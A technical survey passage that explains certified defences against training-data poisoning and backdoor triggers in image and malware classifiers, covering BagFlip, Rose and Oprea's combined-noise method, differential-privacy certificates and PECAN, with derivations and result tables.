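The method needs features with only a few possible values. Zhang and colleagues rounded MNIST pixels to black or white and reduced each malware feature to two values and each CIFAR10 feature to four. At ρ = 0.8, the noise flips an average of 157 of the 784 pixels in each training image and in the test image.

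The certificate covers an attacker who alters up to r of the n training examples, changing up to s features in each of them and in the test input. The changes can differ from one example to the next, so the proof doesn't depend on a consistent trigger pattern. The same value of s applies to both training and test inputs. If an attacker changes two features in each altered training file and five in the test file, the defender has to use s = 5 throughout.

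Zhang and colleagues write FL_s for a budget in which changing the label counts as one of the s changes. Under FL_1, the attacker can change either one pixel of a training image or its label, so a backdoor that changes both needs FL_2. Rose and Oprea point out that, because BagFlip treats the label as one more feature, the number of classes has to equal the number of feature values, and labels have to flip as often as features do. Black-and-white pixels therefore work with two digit classes but not with ten. BagFlip's backdoor results on the full MNIST dataset assume that the attacker does not change the labels.

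### From the vote to a certified radius

The worst-case vote calculation requires the likelihood ratio of every outcome, where an outcome is a noisy training set of k examples together with a noisy test input. There are too many outcomes to list, so Zhang and colleagues group them by two numbers.

The number c counts the altered examples among the k drawn. The number t shows whether the noisy data ended up closer to the clean version or the poisoned one. It is the number of features in which the noisy data differ from the clean version, minus the number in which they differ from the poisoned version. Within a group, every outcome has the same likelihood ratio,

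(γ / ρ)^t

where γ is the probability that noise moves a feature to one particular other value. With two possible values γ is 1 − ρ, and with four it is (1 − ρ)/3.

The formula follows from how each feature contributes to the outcome's probability. A feature that keeps its original value contributes a factor of ρ, and one that changes contributes a factor of γ. A feature the attacker did not touch contributes the same factor to both probabilities, so it cancels in the ratio. This leaves only the s features the attacker changed in each of the c altered examples and in the test input, so t lies between −s(c + 1) and s(c + 1). For black-and-white pixels at ρ = 0.8, each step in t changes the ratio by a factor of four.

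The calculation also needs the probability of each group, which is a product of two factors. The chance of drawing exactly c altered examples is binomial:

(k choose c) · (r/n)^c · (1 − r/n)^(k − c)

The other factor, T(c, t), is the chance that the flips produce the difference t once the sample contains c altered examples. When c is zero, only the test input matters. With a one-pixel trigger on black-and-white images, T(0, −1) is ρ and T(0, 1) is γ, because the noise either keeps the clean value or flips it to the attacker's value. Every altered training example adds another s changed features under the same noise, so it has the same effect on t as the test input has. This gives a recursion:

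T(c, t) = Σ T(c − 1, t − u) · T(0, u), summed over every possible u

With these probabilities and ratios, the defender can run the worst-case calculation for any r. The worst case never improves as r grows, so the defender can find the certified radius by binary search.

The table applies the formulas to MNIST with k = 100, ρ = 0.8 and s = 1. It shows the share of the vote the winning label must exceed if all the remaining votes go to the runner-up.

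| Poisoned training images | Bagging, no trigger | BagFlip, no trigger | BagFlip, one-pixel trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 87.5% |
| 0.5% (300) | 89.4% | 73.9% | 92.3% |
| 1% (600) | Impossible | 89.6% | 95.6% |
| 2% (1,200) | Impossible | 95.5% | 98.5% |

At 0.5% poisoning, 61% of the samples contain no altered image, 30% contain one and 9% contain more. The bagging proof discounts every vote from a sample that contains an altered image. BagFlip's proof can still count some of those votes, because a flipped pixel often makes an altered image look the same as a clean one. But BagFlip's proof requires a much larger majority when the test image may also carry a trigger. At 2% poisoning, the required share of votes is above 98.2%, which is the most that 1,000 models can prove on the MNIST test set, even if their vote is unanimous.

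With the trigger alone, changing one feature can make an outcome at most ρ/γ times as likely, so in the worst case the share of the vote against the winner grows by that factor. To keep that share below half, the winner needs more than 1 − γ/(2ρ) of the vote, which is 87.5% at ρ = 0.8 with black-and-white pixels.

The required vote share rises quickly with trigger size. In the same MNIST setting, a two-pixel trigger requires 96.9% of the vote and a three-pixel trigger 99.2%, even if the attacker has poisoned no training data. A unanimous vote of 1,000 models therefore cannot certify a three-pixel trigger at this noise level. About 2,350 models could if they all agreed, but that would leave almost no margin to cover poisoned training data. Stronger noise would also lower the required share, but it would reduce accuracy.

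Zhang and colleagues also derive a weaker closed formula for the case without a trigger and with two classes. If p is the winner's share of the vote, the prediction is stable whenever

r < n · ln(1 / (4p(1 − p))) / (2ks(ρ − γ) ln(ρ/γ))

In this formula, doubling the sample size k or the number of changed features s halves the provable radius. For p = 0.982 and the MNIST settings above, the formula gives a radius of about 950 images, or 1.6% of the training set. The exact calculation can prove larger radii, and certified some MNIST predictions at 2.5%.

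### Leaving out improbable samples

The number of groups grows with k², and k can be in the hundreds or thousands. But when the attacker has altered few examples, almost no sample contains many altered ones, so Zhang and colleagues ignore every group in which c exceeds a chosen cutoff.

To keep the proof valid, BagFlip subtracts the clean probability of the ignored groups from the winner's share of the vote before doing the worst-case calculation. This in effect assumes that every outcome in those groups produced a vote for the winner on clean data and that none would after poisoning. The resulting bound is never too high, and it is too low by at most δ, the total probability of the ignored groups under poisoning.

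For example, with k = 150 and 0.5% poisoning, a sample contains 0.75 altered examples on average. The chance that it contains more than six is 1.23 × 10⁻⁵, so a cutoff of 6 lowers the bound by at most that much. The cutoff replaces k in the running time, which makes the calculation (150/6)² = 625 times as fast. Zhang and colleagues allowed an error of 10⁻⁴ in all their experiments, which is small compared with the sampling error from using 1,000 models.

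Rose and Oprea later found a faster way to compute the same certificates. BagFlip's preparation time grows with d³ + k²d², where d is the number of features in an example. Their closed formula takes time proportional to k²s², because the features the attacker doesn't change cancel out. For a one-pixel trigger on MNIST, this avoids a factor of d², which is more than 600,000.

### Whether the bound is the best possible

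Zhang and colleagues call their worst-case bound tight, meaning that some learning algorithm would do exactly that badly. Rose and Oprea show that this holds only if the algorithm can use information that BagFlip's models never receive. The calculation counts which examples were drawn as part of the outcome, so the worst-case algorithm may vote differently on two identical noisy training sets if they came from different original examples. BagFlip's models receive only the noisy training set, so they may be more stable than the certificate proves.

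Suppose both one-pixel images in the toy dataset are black and have the same label in the clean data. Drawing either image and keeping its pixel then produces the same training set, so the model must give the same vote. Merging these identical outcomes raises the worst-case vote from 0.8 to 0.875 when the clean vote is 0.95.

It is unclear how much real datasets would gain. The gain comes from noisy examples that could plausibly have come from more than one original. It is probably small on MNIST, because a 784-pixel digit with one pixel in five flipped usually still resembles its own original far more than any other image.

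### What BagFlip certified against triggers

Zhang and colleagues compared BagFlip with FeatFlip and RAB on two-class image datasets. Each certificate covers a one-feature trigger, and the budget is FL_1 in the comparison with FeatFlip and F_1 in the comparison with RAB. For each dataset, the table gives ordinary accuracy, then certified accuracy at three poisoning levels.

| Dataset | Measure | Earlier method | BagFlip, weaker noise | BagFlip, stronger noise |
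|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-17 | Methods compared | FeatFlip | BagFlip-0.95 | BagFlip-0.9 |
| | Accuracy | 98% | 97% | 97% |
| | Certified, no poisoning | 36% | 81% | 72% |
| | Certified, 0.5% poisoning | 0% | 60% | 46% |
| | Certified, 1% poisoning | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| MNIST-01 | Methods compared | RAB | BagFlip-0.8 | BagFlip-0.7 |
| | Accuracy | 100.0% | 99.6% | 99.5% |
| | Certified, no poisoning | 74.4% | 98.4% | 98.0% |
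| | Certified, 1.5% poisoning | 0% | 96.5% | 95.8% |
| | Certified, 3% poisoning | 0% | 84.6% | 91.9% |
| CIFAR10-02 | Methods compared | RAB | BagFlip-0.8 | BagFlip-0.7 |
| | Accuracy | 73.3% | 73.1% | 71.7% |
| | Certified, no poisoning | 0% | 16.8% | 41.0% |
| | Certified, 0.1% poisoning | 0% | 11.0% | 34.6% |
| | Certified, 0.2% poisoning | 0% | 6.8% | 29.2% |

The best result is on MNIST-01, where BagFlip-0.7 certified 91.9% of the test images against a one-pixel trigger and 380 altered training images. Zeros and ones are easy to tell apart, even with 30% of the pixels flipped and only 50 training images per model.

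#### The comparison with FeatFlip

FeatFlip's results come from a training set of only 100 images. Its computation grows with the size of the training set, and a lookup table for full MNIST would need about 8,000 terabytes of memory. BagFlip's computation depends instead on the number of images sampled for each model, so it could draw samples of 100 from all 13,007 MNIST-17 training images.

The difference in training set size also affects how to read the percentages. FeatFlip's 36% is for a one-pixel trigger and one altered image out of the 100 it trained on, so as a share of its own training set the result would belong in the 1% row, where BagFlip-0.9 has 4%. The zeros make sense only if the percentages are shares of the full MNIST-17 training set. In absolute numbers, BagFlip's certificates cover far more altered images. BagFlip-0.95 certified 60% of the test images with 0.5% of MNIST-17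 altered, which is 65 images.

#### The comparison with RAB

Zhang and colleagues took RAB's figures from the RAB paper and argued that a budget of one changed feature matches an L2 budget of 1, since feature values lie between 0 and 1 and changing one moves an image by an L2 distance of at most 1. But an L2 budget of 1 also allows faint changes to the whole image, so RAB has to defend against more triggers in this comparison. Rose and Oprea note that BagFlip can prove no more than plain bagging against an attacker with an L2 budget, because such an attacker may change every feature slightly.

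For this comparison, Zhang and colleagues first poisoned the training data, using BadNets to alter 10% of the examples, as in the RAB paper. The certificates in the table prove that the vote around this poisoned dataset is stable against further changes of up to 3% on MNIST-01 and 0.2% on CIFAR10-02. Because these limits are below 10%, the certificates do not prove that the original clean data would have led to the same labels. An F_1 certificate also assumes that the training labels are unchanged, whereas BadNets normally relabels the images it marks.

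The comparison with RAB also omits the Bonferroni correction, because each RAB certificate covers a single prediction. The 99.9% confidence therefore applies to each test image separately, not to the whole test set.

#### What the trigger alone costs

The rows without poisoning show the effect of the trigger alone. On CIFAR10-02, BagFlip-0.8 classified 73.1% of the test images correctly but could certify only 16.8% against a one-feature trigger. Adding 0.2% poisoning lowered the certified share by another 10 points. The trigger therefore reduces the certified share far more than the poisoning does, and bagging already offers good protection against poisoning.

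If CIFAR10-02 uses the same four levels as full CIFAR10, the winning label at ρ = 0.8 needs more than 95.8% of the vote for the certificate to cover the trigger, so almost every model has to agree on the label of a photograph in which noise has changed a fifth of the 3,072 features. At ρ = 0.7 the required share falls to 92.9%. This lower threshold explains how stronger noise could raise certified accuracy to 41.0% while slightly lowering ordinary accuracy. On MNIST-17, weaker noise certified more without poisoning (BagFlip-0.95 beat BagFlip-0.9), so defenders have to find the right noise level by experiment.

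The certificate needs s = 3 to cover an arbitrary change to all three colour channels of a pixel. With four levels per feature, the winning label would need 99.97% of the vote at ρ = 0.8, or 99.6% at ρ = 0.7. Even without the Bonferroni correction, a unanimous vote of 1,000 models establishes only a share of at least 99.2%, so neither version in the table could have certified a one-pixel trigger on these photographs.

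#### Larger datasets

BagFlip also produced certificates against one-feature triggers on all ten MNIST digits and on Contagio, the set of PDF files. No earlier method had produced useful certificates on either. But on full CIFAR10, BagFlip certified no test images, even with no poisoning. On EMBER, the certified radii were almost zero, and the plotted results stop at 0.004% poisoning, or 24 of the 600,000 training files.

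For EMBER, Zhang and colleagues used k = 3,000 and ρ = 0.95. By the formulas above, even a unanimous vote of 1,000 models could cover only about 30 altered files alongside a one-feature trigger. A smaller k would raise this limit but give each model less data to learn from. The malware attack of Severi and colleagues used 6,000 altered files and an eight-feature trigger, which far exceeded both budgets.

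### Where noise stops helping

BagFlip can also certify predictions against poisoned training data only, leaving the test input unchanged. Zhang and colleagues compared it in this setting with the bagging certificate of Jia and colleagues. The table shows certified accuracy on MNIST when the attacker can change one pixel in each altered image but no labels.

| Method | No poisoning | 0.5% | 1% | 1.5% | 2% | 2.5% |
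|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bagging, k = 100 | 94.5% | 66.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Bagging, k = 80 | 93.6% | 71.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| BagFlip-0.9, k = 100 | 93.6% | 76.0% | 27.7% | 4.0% | 0% | 0% |
| BagFlip-0.8, k = 100 | 90.7% | 73.9% | 46.2% | 33.4% | 24.2% | 5.1% |

Bagging with k = 80 is the fairer comparison for BagFlip-0.9, since the two have the same ordinary accuracy. BagFlip certifies more images than bagging at 0.5% poisoning. At 1%, it certifies more than a quarter of the test images, while both versions of bagging certify none. On EMBER, with one changed feature per file, BagFlip-0.95 certifies 57% of the test files at 0.2% poisoning, compared with 15% for bagging at the same ordinary accuracy.

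This advantage depends on the attacker changing very few features. Zhang and colleagues repeated the MNIST experiment with BagFlip-0.8 for s = 1, 2, 4 and 8, and certified accuracy fell with each increase in s. At s = 8, BagFlip did worse than bagging, and its curve was almost the same as for an attacker who can rewrite whole images. Against that attacker, bagging with k = 100 certified 61% of the test images at 0.53% poisoning, compared with 57% for BagFlip-0.9 and 39% for BagFlip-0.8.

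Noise helps only when it makes clean and altered images hard to distinguish. If one pixel differs, noise at ρ = 0.8 can turn both versions into the same image up to 40% of the time. With eight changed pixels, this falls to about 7%. A model whose training sample includes such an image is then nearly as exposed as under plain bagging, and the noise makes it less accurate. For larger changes, a defender who needs a certificate only for training data is usually better off without the noise.

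EMBER was a partial exception. Against an attacker who can rewrite whole files, BagFlip-0.95 certified 30% of the test files at 0.2% poisoning, while bagging with the same ordinary accuracy certified 15%. At 0.15% poisoning, bagging led by 68% to 62%. Bagging alone cannot give a joint certificate, because without noise on the test input the proof cannot cover even a one-feature trigger.

### Cost and the limit on reusing models

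Training 1,000 models on MNIST took about 16 hours on one GPU, roughly the same as for bagging, because adding noise takes little time. BagFlip also has to compute a lookup table that gives the certified radius for every possible pair of vote counts for the winner and the runner-up. Computing the table exactly took 85 hours on one processor core, and leaving out improbable samples reduced this to 2 hours. The equivalent table for bagging took 16 seconds. To certify a prediction, BagFlip then runs all 1,000 models on noisy copies of the input and looks up the result in the table.

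The defender cannot reuse these models indefinitely. They are a random sample of the models BagFlip could have trained, and the sample may misrepresent the true vote on some inputs. The chance of this is small for each input, but over enough inputs some certificates will probably be wrong. The Bonferroni correction therefore covers only a fixed number of predictions, after which the defender must retrain.

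Planning for more predictions lowers certified accuracy fairly little. On MNIST, a unanimous vote counts as 99.1% for a single prediction, 98.2% for 10,000 and 97.7% for a million. The training time is about six seconds per prediction when spread over 10,000 predictions. But a defender who wanted the uncorrected guarantees of the RAB comparison would have to repeat the full training for every prediction.

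A second difficulty is that the confidence calculation assumes that the inputs do not depend on which models were sampled. An attacker who can query the deployed models repeatedly could search for inputs on which this sample is misleading. Retraining limits how long such a search remains useful, but the Bonferroni correction for a fixed list of inputs does not account for inputs found this way.

BagFlip's models are difficult to reuse across certificates because their training sets are random. Rose and Oprea describe an alternative that splits the training data into a fixed number of disjoint parts, trains one model on each without adding noise, and randomizes only the test input. The defender can reuse these models for any number of certificates and draw fresh noise for each new input.

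## Accounting for training noise and test noise together

BagFlip's proof works for only one kind of noise. It groups outcomes by how many features the noise has flipped, so a defender who prefers Gaussian noise, or who wants labels to flip at a different rate from pixels, must derive a new certificate. Two papers from 2026 replace these case-by-case proofs with rules for combining parts. Rose and Oprea combine random sampling of the training data with many kinds of noise on features, labels and the test input. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy*, by Saxena and colleagues, combines randomized training procedures, including one designed to protect private data, with noise on the test input.

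### The hockey-stick divergence and the privacy profile

Both methods bound how far an attack can raise the share of votes against the winning label. They use the hockey-stick divergence, which compares the probability of each outcome on poisoned data with its probability on clean data. For a factor α of at least 1, the divergence δ(α) is the total amount by which the poisoned probability exceeds α times the clean probability, summed over the outcomes where it does. When α = 1, the divergence is 0 if the attack changes nothing and 1 if the clean and poisoned data have no outcome in common.

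Let V be the share of votes against the winner on clean data, and V′ the share on poisoned data. Then

V′ ≤ αV + δ(α)

because no set of outcomes can exceed α times its clean probability by more than the total excess. The inequality holds for every α, so the defender can try many values and keep the lowest bound.

On the toy dataset with two one-pixel images, this gives the same answer as the worst-case vote. Poisoning made only one outcome more likely, raising its probability from 0.1 to 0.4, so the divergence is 0.4 − 0.1α until it reaches zero at α = 4. The winner had 0.95 of the clean vote, so V is 0.05.

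| α | δ(α) | Bound on the votes against the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.25 |

The lowest bound is 0.20, which leaves the winner with 0.8, the same result as the greedy calculation. With more than two labels, the defender also applies the inequality to the runner-up's votes.

A defender doesn't know which attack to expect, so δ(α) has to be the largest divergence that any attack within the budgets can cause. In differential privacy, this function of α is called the privacy profile. Differential privacy limits how much one person's record can change the probabilities of an algorithm's outputs, so that the outputs reveal little about whether the record was in the data. Its standard definition is the inequality above, applied to any event instead of only to votes against the winner. A limit on what a model reveals about a few records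 therefore also limits how much a few poisoned records can affect a vote.

Earlier privacy-based certificates used only one value of α or a looser summary of the profile. If the defender knows the exact profile for every α, no method that uses only the vote shares can prove a stronger guarantee.

### One formula for all the budgets

Rose and Oprea set separate budgets for the number of altered training examples, the changes to their features, the changes to their labels, and the changes to the test input. Each vote follows the same steps as in BagFlip, with k of the n training examples drawn for each model, but the defender can choose different kinds of noise for the features and the labels.

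With Gaussian noise, this is hard to analyse directly because any noisy training set could have come from any of the n^k possible samples, so its probability is a sum of n^k terms. Rose and Oprea avoid the sum by comparing clean and poisoned data one draw at a time. The positions drawn from the dataset have the same probability in both cases, and the divergence for the whole procedure is at most the average of the divergences for the separate draws.

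Most of those draws are interchangeable. For a given attack budget, the bound on a draw depends only on s, the number of altered examples in it. The average over n^k draws becomes a sum with k + 1 terms:

δ(α) ≤ Σ P(s) · δ_s(α), for s from 0 to k

As in BagFlip's proof, P(s) is the binomial probability of drawing s altered examples.

For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, each δ_s depends only on the distance between the clean and the poisoned data, measured in standard deviations. If the attacker can change each altered example by an L2 distance of ε_f and the test input by ε_te, the largest possible distance is

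d = √(s · ε_f² + ε_te²) / σ

and the divergence is

δ_s(α) = Φ(d/2 − ln α / d) − α · Φ(−d/2 − ln α / d)

The trigger in the test input contributes ε_te² to every sample the defender draws, even one with no altered examples. Each altered example in the sample adds ε_f². Altered examples outside the sample add nothing, whereas in RAB all of them count.

The table applies these formulas to MNIST-17, the set of ones and sevens, with k = 100, σ = 1 and changes of at most 1 to each altered training image and to the test image. The last column gives the total change that RAB would have to cover at the same noise level, including the change to the test image.

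| Poisoned training images | Average number in a sample | Vote share the winner needs | Total change for RAB, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 84.1% | 1.0 |
| 65 (0.5%) | 0.5 | 88.4% | 8.1 |
| 130 (1%) | 1 | 91.5% | 11.4 |
| 260 (2%) | 2 | 95.4% | 16.2 |

A unanimous vote of 10,000 models is enough to prove a share of about 99.85% for every image in the MNIST-17 test set. With σ = 1, RAB can then cover a total change of 2.96, which is enough for seven marked training images and the trigger. Covering 260 images would require noise more than five times as strong. With sampling, the same noise is enough whenever about 95% of the models agree.

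### Backdoor results against RAB

Rose and Oprea tested the method on four image datasets, using the same limit for the training images and the test image. They ran RAB at the same noise levels on the full training sets.

| Dataset | L2 limit | Images per model (k) | Noise levels (σ) | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 300 | 0.75 and 1 | 10,000 |
| MNIST-17 | 1 | 100 | 0.75 and 1 | 10,000 |
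| CIFAR10 | 0.5 | 1,000 | 0.5 and 0.75 | 1,000 |
| CIFAR10-02 | 0.5 | 100 | 0.35 and 0.5 | 1,000 |

On MNIST-17, the new method certified over 45% of the test images at 2% poisoning (260 altered training images), while RAB certified none beyond 0.5%. The comparison favours the new method because RAB's certificates must also cover attackers who spread their changes over the entire training set.

The result also looks strong beside BagFlip, which certified at most 4% of the same test images at 1% poisoning, even though the trigger could change only one feature. But BagFlip's figure comes from 1,000 models instead of 10,000, and BagFlip allows the attacker to change a label instead of a pixel.

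As with RAB, the main gap in these backdoor results is that they don't cover changes to labels. Rose and Oprea assumed that the attacker doesn't change them, and they added no label noise.

The triggers are also small. On MNIST, a limit of 1 allows the attacker to turn one pixel from black to white, or to change all 784 pixels by about nine of the usual 256 grey levels. Turning two pixels from black to white exceeds the limit, because it is a change of 1.41. On CIFAR10, a limit of 0.5 is too small to change even one colour channel of one pixel across its full range.

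The method needs strong noise even for these triggers. At σ = 1, the noise on each pixel has a standard deviation as large as the difference between black and white. A model can still tell ones from sevens by combining evidence from hundreds of pixels, but it tolerates much less noise when classifying photographs of ten kinds of object. For CIFAR10, Rose and Oprea chose lower noise levels than for MNIST-17 and ten times as many images per model.

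### Recovering BagFlip and extending it to labels

If BagFlip's noise replaces the Gaussian noise, the same sum gives exactly BagFlip's certificates. It also gives the bagging certificate of Jia and colleagues when there is no noise. Rose and Oprea's version is faster to compute and can handle several feature budgets in parallel.

Separate budgets for training and test files make some of these certificates stronger. If an attacker changes two features in each altered training file and five in the test file, BagFlip has to count a sample with three altered training files as 4 × 5 = 20 changed features. With separate budgets, the count is 3 × 2 + 5 = 11.

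The new method also handles label changes that BagFlip cannot. Rose and Oprea calculate the effect of label flips separately and then combine it with the effect of the feature noise, which can be Gaussian. The number of classes no longer has to match the number of pixel values, and labels can flip less often than pixels.

They tested this on attackers who change both features and labels but add no trigger to the test input. The noise kept each label with probability 0.9. On MNIST-17, the method certified some predictions at up to 3.5% poisoning when each model trained on 30 images. Plain bagging with samples of that size cannot certify any prediction above 2.3% poisoning, even with a unanimous vote.

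Label noise improved on plain bagging only for the two-class datasets. Rose and Oprea attribute this to the importance of the label, which is the model's only information about what an image shows, whereas a noisy image still has many informative pixels. Noise that is equally damaging to learning also provides less protection when there are more classes. If noise changes 10% of the labels, it can give a clean and an altered example the same label 20% of the time with two classes, but only 11% of the time with ten.

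### When noise on the training data stops paying

Like BagFlip's noise, Gaussian noise on the training images helps only against small changes. Rose and Oprea measured this on MNIST without a trigger, with k = 100 and σ = 0.5. When the attacker could change each altered image by an L2 distance of at most 1, the certified radius was much larger than when the attacker could rewrite whole images. With a limit of 2, the two radii were nearly the same.

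According to the formulas, the advantage disappears so quickly because the noise distributions around the clean and the altered image overlap much less as the change grows. At σ = 0.5, they overlap by 32% for a change of 1, which is two standard deviations, but by only 5% for a change of 2, which is four. A limit of 2 covers just four pixels turned from black to white.

Rose and Oprea therefore prefer plain bagging against large changes. They do not know the best balance between smaller samples and stronger noise.

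Other kinds of noise did not change these findings much. Rose and Oprea also tried Laplace noise, which produces more extreme values than Gaussian noise, and uniform noise, which never exceeds a fixed size. Uniform noise was competitive only when the attacker's limit applied to the sum of the absolute pixel changes and the poisoning rate stayed below about 1.2%. Laplace noise slightly outperformed Gaussian noise under the same kind of limit, but only at poisoning rates of 1.5% or more.

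### Fixed training parts with noise on the test input

A defender who drops the training noise still needs noise on the test input to cover a trigger. Saxena and colleagues combine test noise with deep partition aggregation, which trains one model on each of N disjoint parts of the training data. Each vote comes from running one of the N models, chosen at random, on a noisy copy of the input.

Suppose the attacker has changed R of the N parts. With probability R/N, the vote comes from a model trained on a changed part. The proof makes no assumption about how such a model behaves, so it counts this entire probability as excess. Otherwise the model is the same as on clean data, and only the trigger can change its vote. If δ_b is the privacy profile of the test noise, the combined profile for α of at least 1 is

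δ_c(α) = R/N + (1 − R/N) · δ_b(α)

For example, suppose R/N is 0.1 and the winner has 95% of the clean vote. In the worst case, all the models from changed parts voted for the winner before the change, and all of them switch. The 5% of votes against the winner then all come from the other 90% of the models, so the winner has 0.85 / 0.9 = 94.4% of the vote among the untouched models.

A trigger as long as one standard deviation of the test noise can reduce this 94.4% to 72.3%. Multiplying by 0.9 gives a final share of about 0.65, which is enough to certify the prediction when there are two labels. A trigger of 1.5 standard deviations leaves a final share of about 0.48, so the proof fails.

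| Trigger length, in standard deviations | Winner's share, no poisoning | Winner's share, 10% of parts changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| 1.5 | 0.56 | 0.48 |

The prediction survives either the poisoning or the longer trigger alone, but the proof does not cover the two together.

The altered examples can have any content and any label, so this certificate covers relabelling, which Rose and Oprea's backdoor experiments do not include. But R has to count changed parts, and if a hash assigns examples to parts, replacing one example can change two parts. Saxena and colleagues count a substitution as one change, while Rose and Oprea, who derive the same rule from their own method, count it as two. With 100 parts, the worked example therefore covers ten inserted images or five replaced ones.

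The same reasoning applies to bagging if the defender replaces R/N with the chance that a sample contains an altered example. With k = 100 and 300 of the 60,000 MNIST images altered, that chance is 39%. A clean vote of 99% would still leave the winner with 53% of the vote after a trigger of one standard deviation. This calculation allows the attacker to change those 300 images and their labels in any way. In practice, though, 99% of the models would have to recognise a noisy digit after training on only 100 images each.

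The defender can reuse the same N models for any number of inputs. Each input gets fresh noise, so an attacker who queries the models cannot learn the noise in advance. The certificates are statistical because the defender estimates the vote from a finite number of noisy copies. The defender can increase confidence by making more predictions, without any more training.

### Private training as a joint defence

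Instead of dividing or altering the data, a defender can randomize the training algorithm itself. Differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD, does this at every training step:

1. Include each training example in the current batch with a small probability q.
2. For each example in the batch, calculate the gradient, which gives the change to the model that would most quickly reduce its error on that example. If the gradient is longer than a fixed limit, shorten it to the limit.
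3. Add up the gradients, add Gaussian noise, and update the model with the result.

An altered example can therefore shift a step by at most the limit, and only when it is in the batch. The number of altered examples in a batch follows a binomial distribution, as in Rose and Oprea's random samples. But here the noise acts on the model's updates, not the images, so the attacker can change an example in any way without increasing its maximum effect.

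Training takes thousands of steps, and the attacker has a chance to influence each one. Because the noise is independent across steps, the likelihood ratios multiply and their logarithms add. Saxena and colleagues compute the distribution of the sum numerically with Google's differential privacy library, which rounds so that the resulting profile is never too low. They treat the test noise as one more step, with a shift equal to the length of the trigger.

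An attacker who makes R insertions or deletions can divide them in R + 1 ways. Saxena and colleagues check each division separately and keep the weakest guarantee, which is still stronger than the guarantee from a single profile that covers every division. For poisoning without a trigger, they show that this is the strongest guarantee provable from the vote shares alone if the analysis treats the rest of the training procedure as a black box.

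#### How many altered examples DP-SGD can cover

In the experiments, the noise in each step had a standard deviation of three times the gradient limit, and an average batch contained 128 images. Saxena and colleagues found that each step then behaves almost like ordinary Gaussian noise with standard deviation 3/q. This gives a simple approximation for the whole procedure. After T steps, the total distance in standard deviations is

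d ≈ √((R · q · √T / 3)² + t²)

where R is the number of insertions and deletions and t is the length of the trigger, in standard deviations of the test noise. With two labels, the prediction is stable if d is below Φ⁻¹(p), where p is the winner's share of the vote.

On CIFAR10, q is 128/50,000, and ten passes through the data take about 3,900 steps. Each inserted or deleted image then adds about 0.053 to the training part of the distance. The table uses the approximation to compare DP-SGD with deep partition aggregation when the clean vote is 99% for both.

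| Trigger length, in standard deviations | Insertions or deletions covered, 100 parts | Insertions or deletions covered, DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48 | 43 |
| 1 | 42 | 39 |
| 2 | 16 | 22 |

The two methods cover similar numbers of images, and both limits are below 0.1% of the CIFAR10 training set. DP-SGD loses less protection as the trigger grows because the training and test distances combine as squares. But the table is based on an assumption of equal vote shares, and in practice the training noise may make DP-SGD models less accurate. Fewer training steps would extend the guarantee but give the model less time to learn.

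#### The joint experiments

Saxena and colleagues computed joint certificates for both designs with an L2 limit on the trigger. On CIFAR10, they compared 100 parts with ten passes of DP-SGD. On MNIST, they compared 100 and 130 parts with eight passes. The attacker could insert or delete images with any content. However small the trigger is, no certificate can cover 50 insertions with 100 parts or 65 with 130 parts. Those limits are about 0.1% of either training set.

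On MNIST-17, Rose and Oprea could certify predictions against 260 altered images, but only if the attacker kept the labels and changed each image by an L2 distance of at most 1. Saxena and colleagues can certify predictions against a few dozen images at most, but the attacker can put anything in them.

In another MNIST experiment, Saxena and colleagues also limited the change to each training image. They added Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.2 to the training images, trained with DP-SGD for eight passes, and allowed a trigger of length 0.2. That trigger can change one pixel by a fifth of the range from black to white, or every pixel by less than two grey levels.

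In this experiment, adding noise to the images reduces the attack's effect before training begins. The theorem multiplies the DP-SGD profile by the total variation distance between the noisy clean images and the noisy altered ones. For a change of length 0.2, this factor is 0.38. The proof supports this factor if 0.2 is the combined length of the changes to all the altered images. If ten images can each change by 0.2, their combined change is 0.63 and the factor rises to 0.89, so most of the benefit disappears.

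Both designs started from an image network that others had already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The certificates therefore cover poison in the MNIST or CIFAR10 data but not in ImageNet.

For poisoning without a trigger, the new analysis certified more predictions than earlier accounting methods for DP-SGD. Saxena and colleagues also corrected the earlier work's mistaken assumption that several altered examples could shift a training step no further than one could. They compared their results with both the original and corrected versions.

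Certifying DP-SGD takes a lot of compute because the vote is over complete training runs. Each sampled model takes thousands of noisy steps to train, and the defender needs many models to estimate the winning class's share of the vote. Deep partition aggregation with 100 parts needs only 100 models, each trained on a hundredth of the data.

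## Disjoint training sets with a trigger check on each model: PECAN

Deep partition aggregation can cover a trigger without noise if the defender also checks whether the trigger could change each model's vote. PECAN, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2023 and revised in 2024, runs this check with existing certifiers, which are programs that compute evasion certificates for single networks. PECAN uses no sampling, so its joint certificates are deterministic.

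### How PECAN votes

To classify an input x, PECAN works as follows:

1. As in deep partition aggregation, a hash function divides the training data into n disjoint parts, and the base learner trains one network on each.
2. Each network votes on x, and the certifier tries to prove that no trigger within the budget would change that vote. If the proof fails, the network counts as an abstention.
3. PECAN returns the label with the most votes, including those of abstaining networks, and computes a certified radius.

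Let N₁ be the number of certified votes for the winning label, N₂ the number of certified votes for the runner-up and N₃ the number of abstentions. The certified radius, in insertions and deletions, is

⌊(N₁ − N₂ − N₃ − t) / 2⌋

where t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. If the expression inside the brackets is negative, there is no certificate. With no abstentions, the formula is the one for deep partition aggregation.

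To see where it comes from, suppose the attacker makes r insertions or deletions. Each one alters a single part, so at most r networks differ from those that clean data would have produced. In the worst case, all r had certified votes for the winner and now vote for the runner-up. The trigger can do the same to every abstaining network, but it cannot change a certified vote of a network whose training data the attacker left alone. The winner therefore keeps at least N₁ − r votes, and the runner-up gets at most N₂ + N₃ + r. The winner stays ahead as long as

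N₁ − r ≥ N₂ + N₃ + r + t

and solving for r gives the radius.

With 30 certified votes for the winner, 5 for the runner-up and 10 abstentions, the radius is 7. Seven changes leave the winner with at least 23 votes and the runner-up with at most 22, but an eighth could reverse the result.

An abstention lowers the radius as much as a certified vote for the runner-up. When a network that supported the winner loses its certificate, N₁ falls by one and N₃ rises by one, which lowers the radius by one. The table shows this for 45 networks, five of which cast certified votes for the runner-up.

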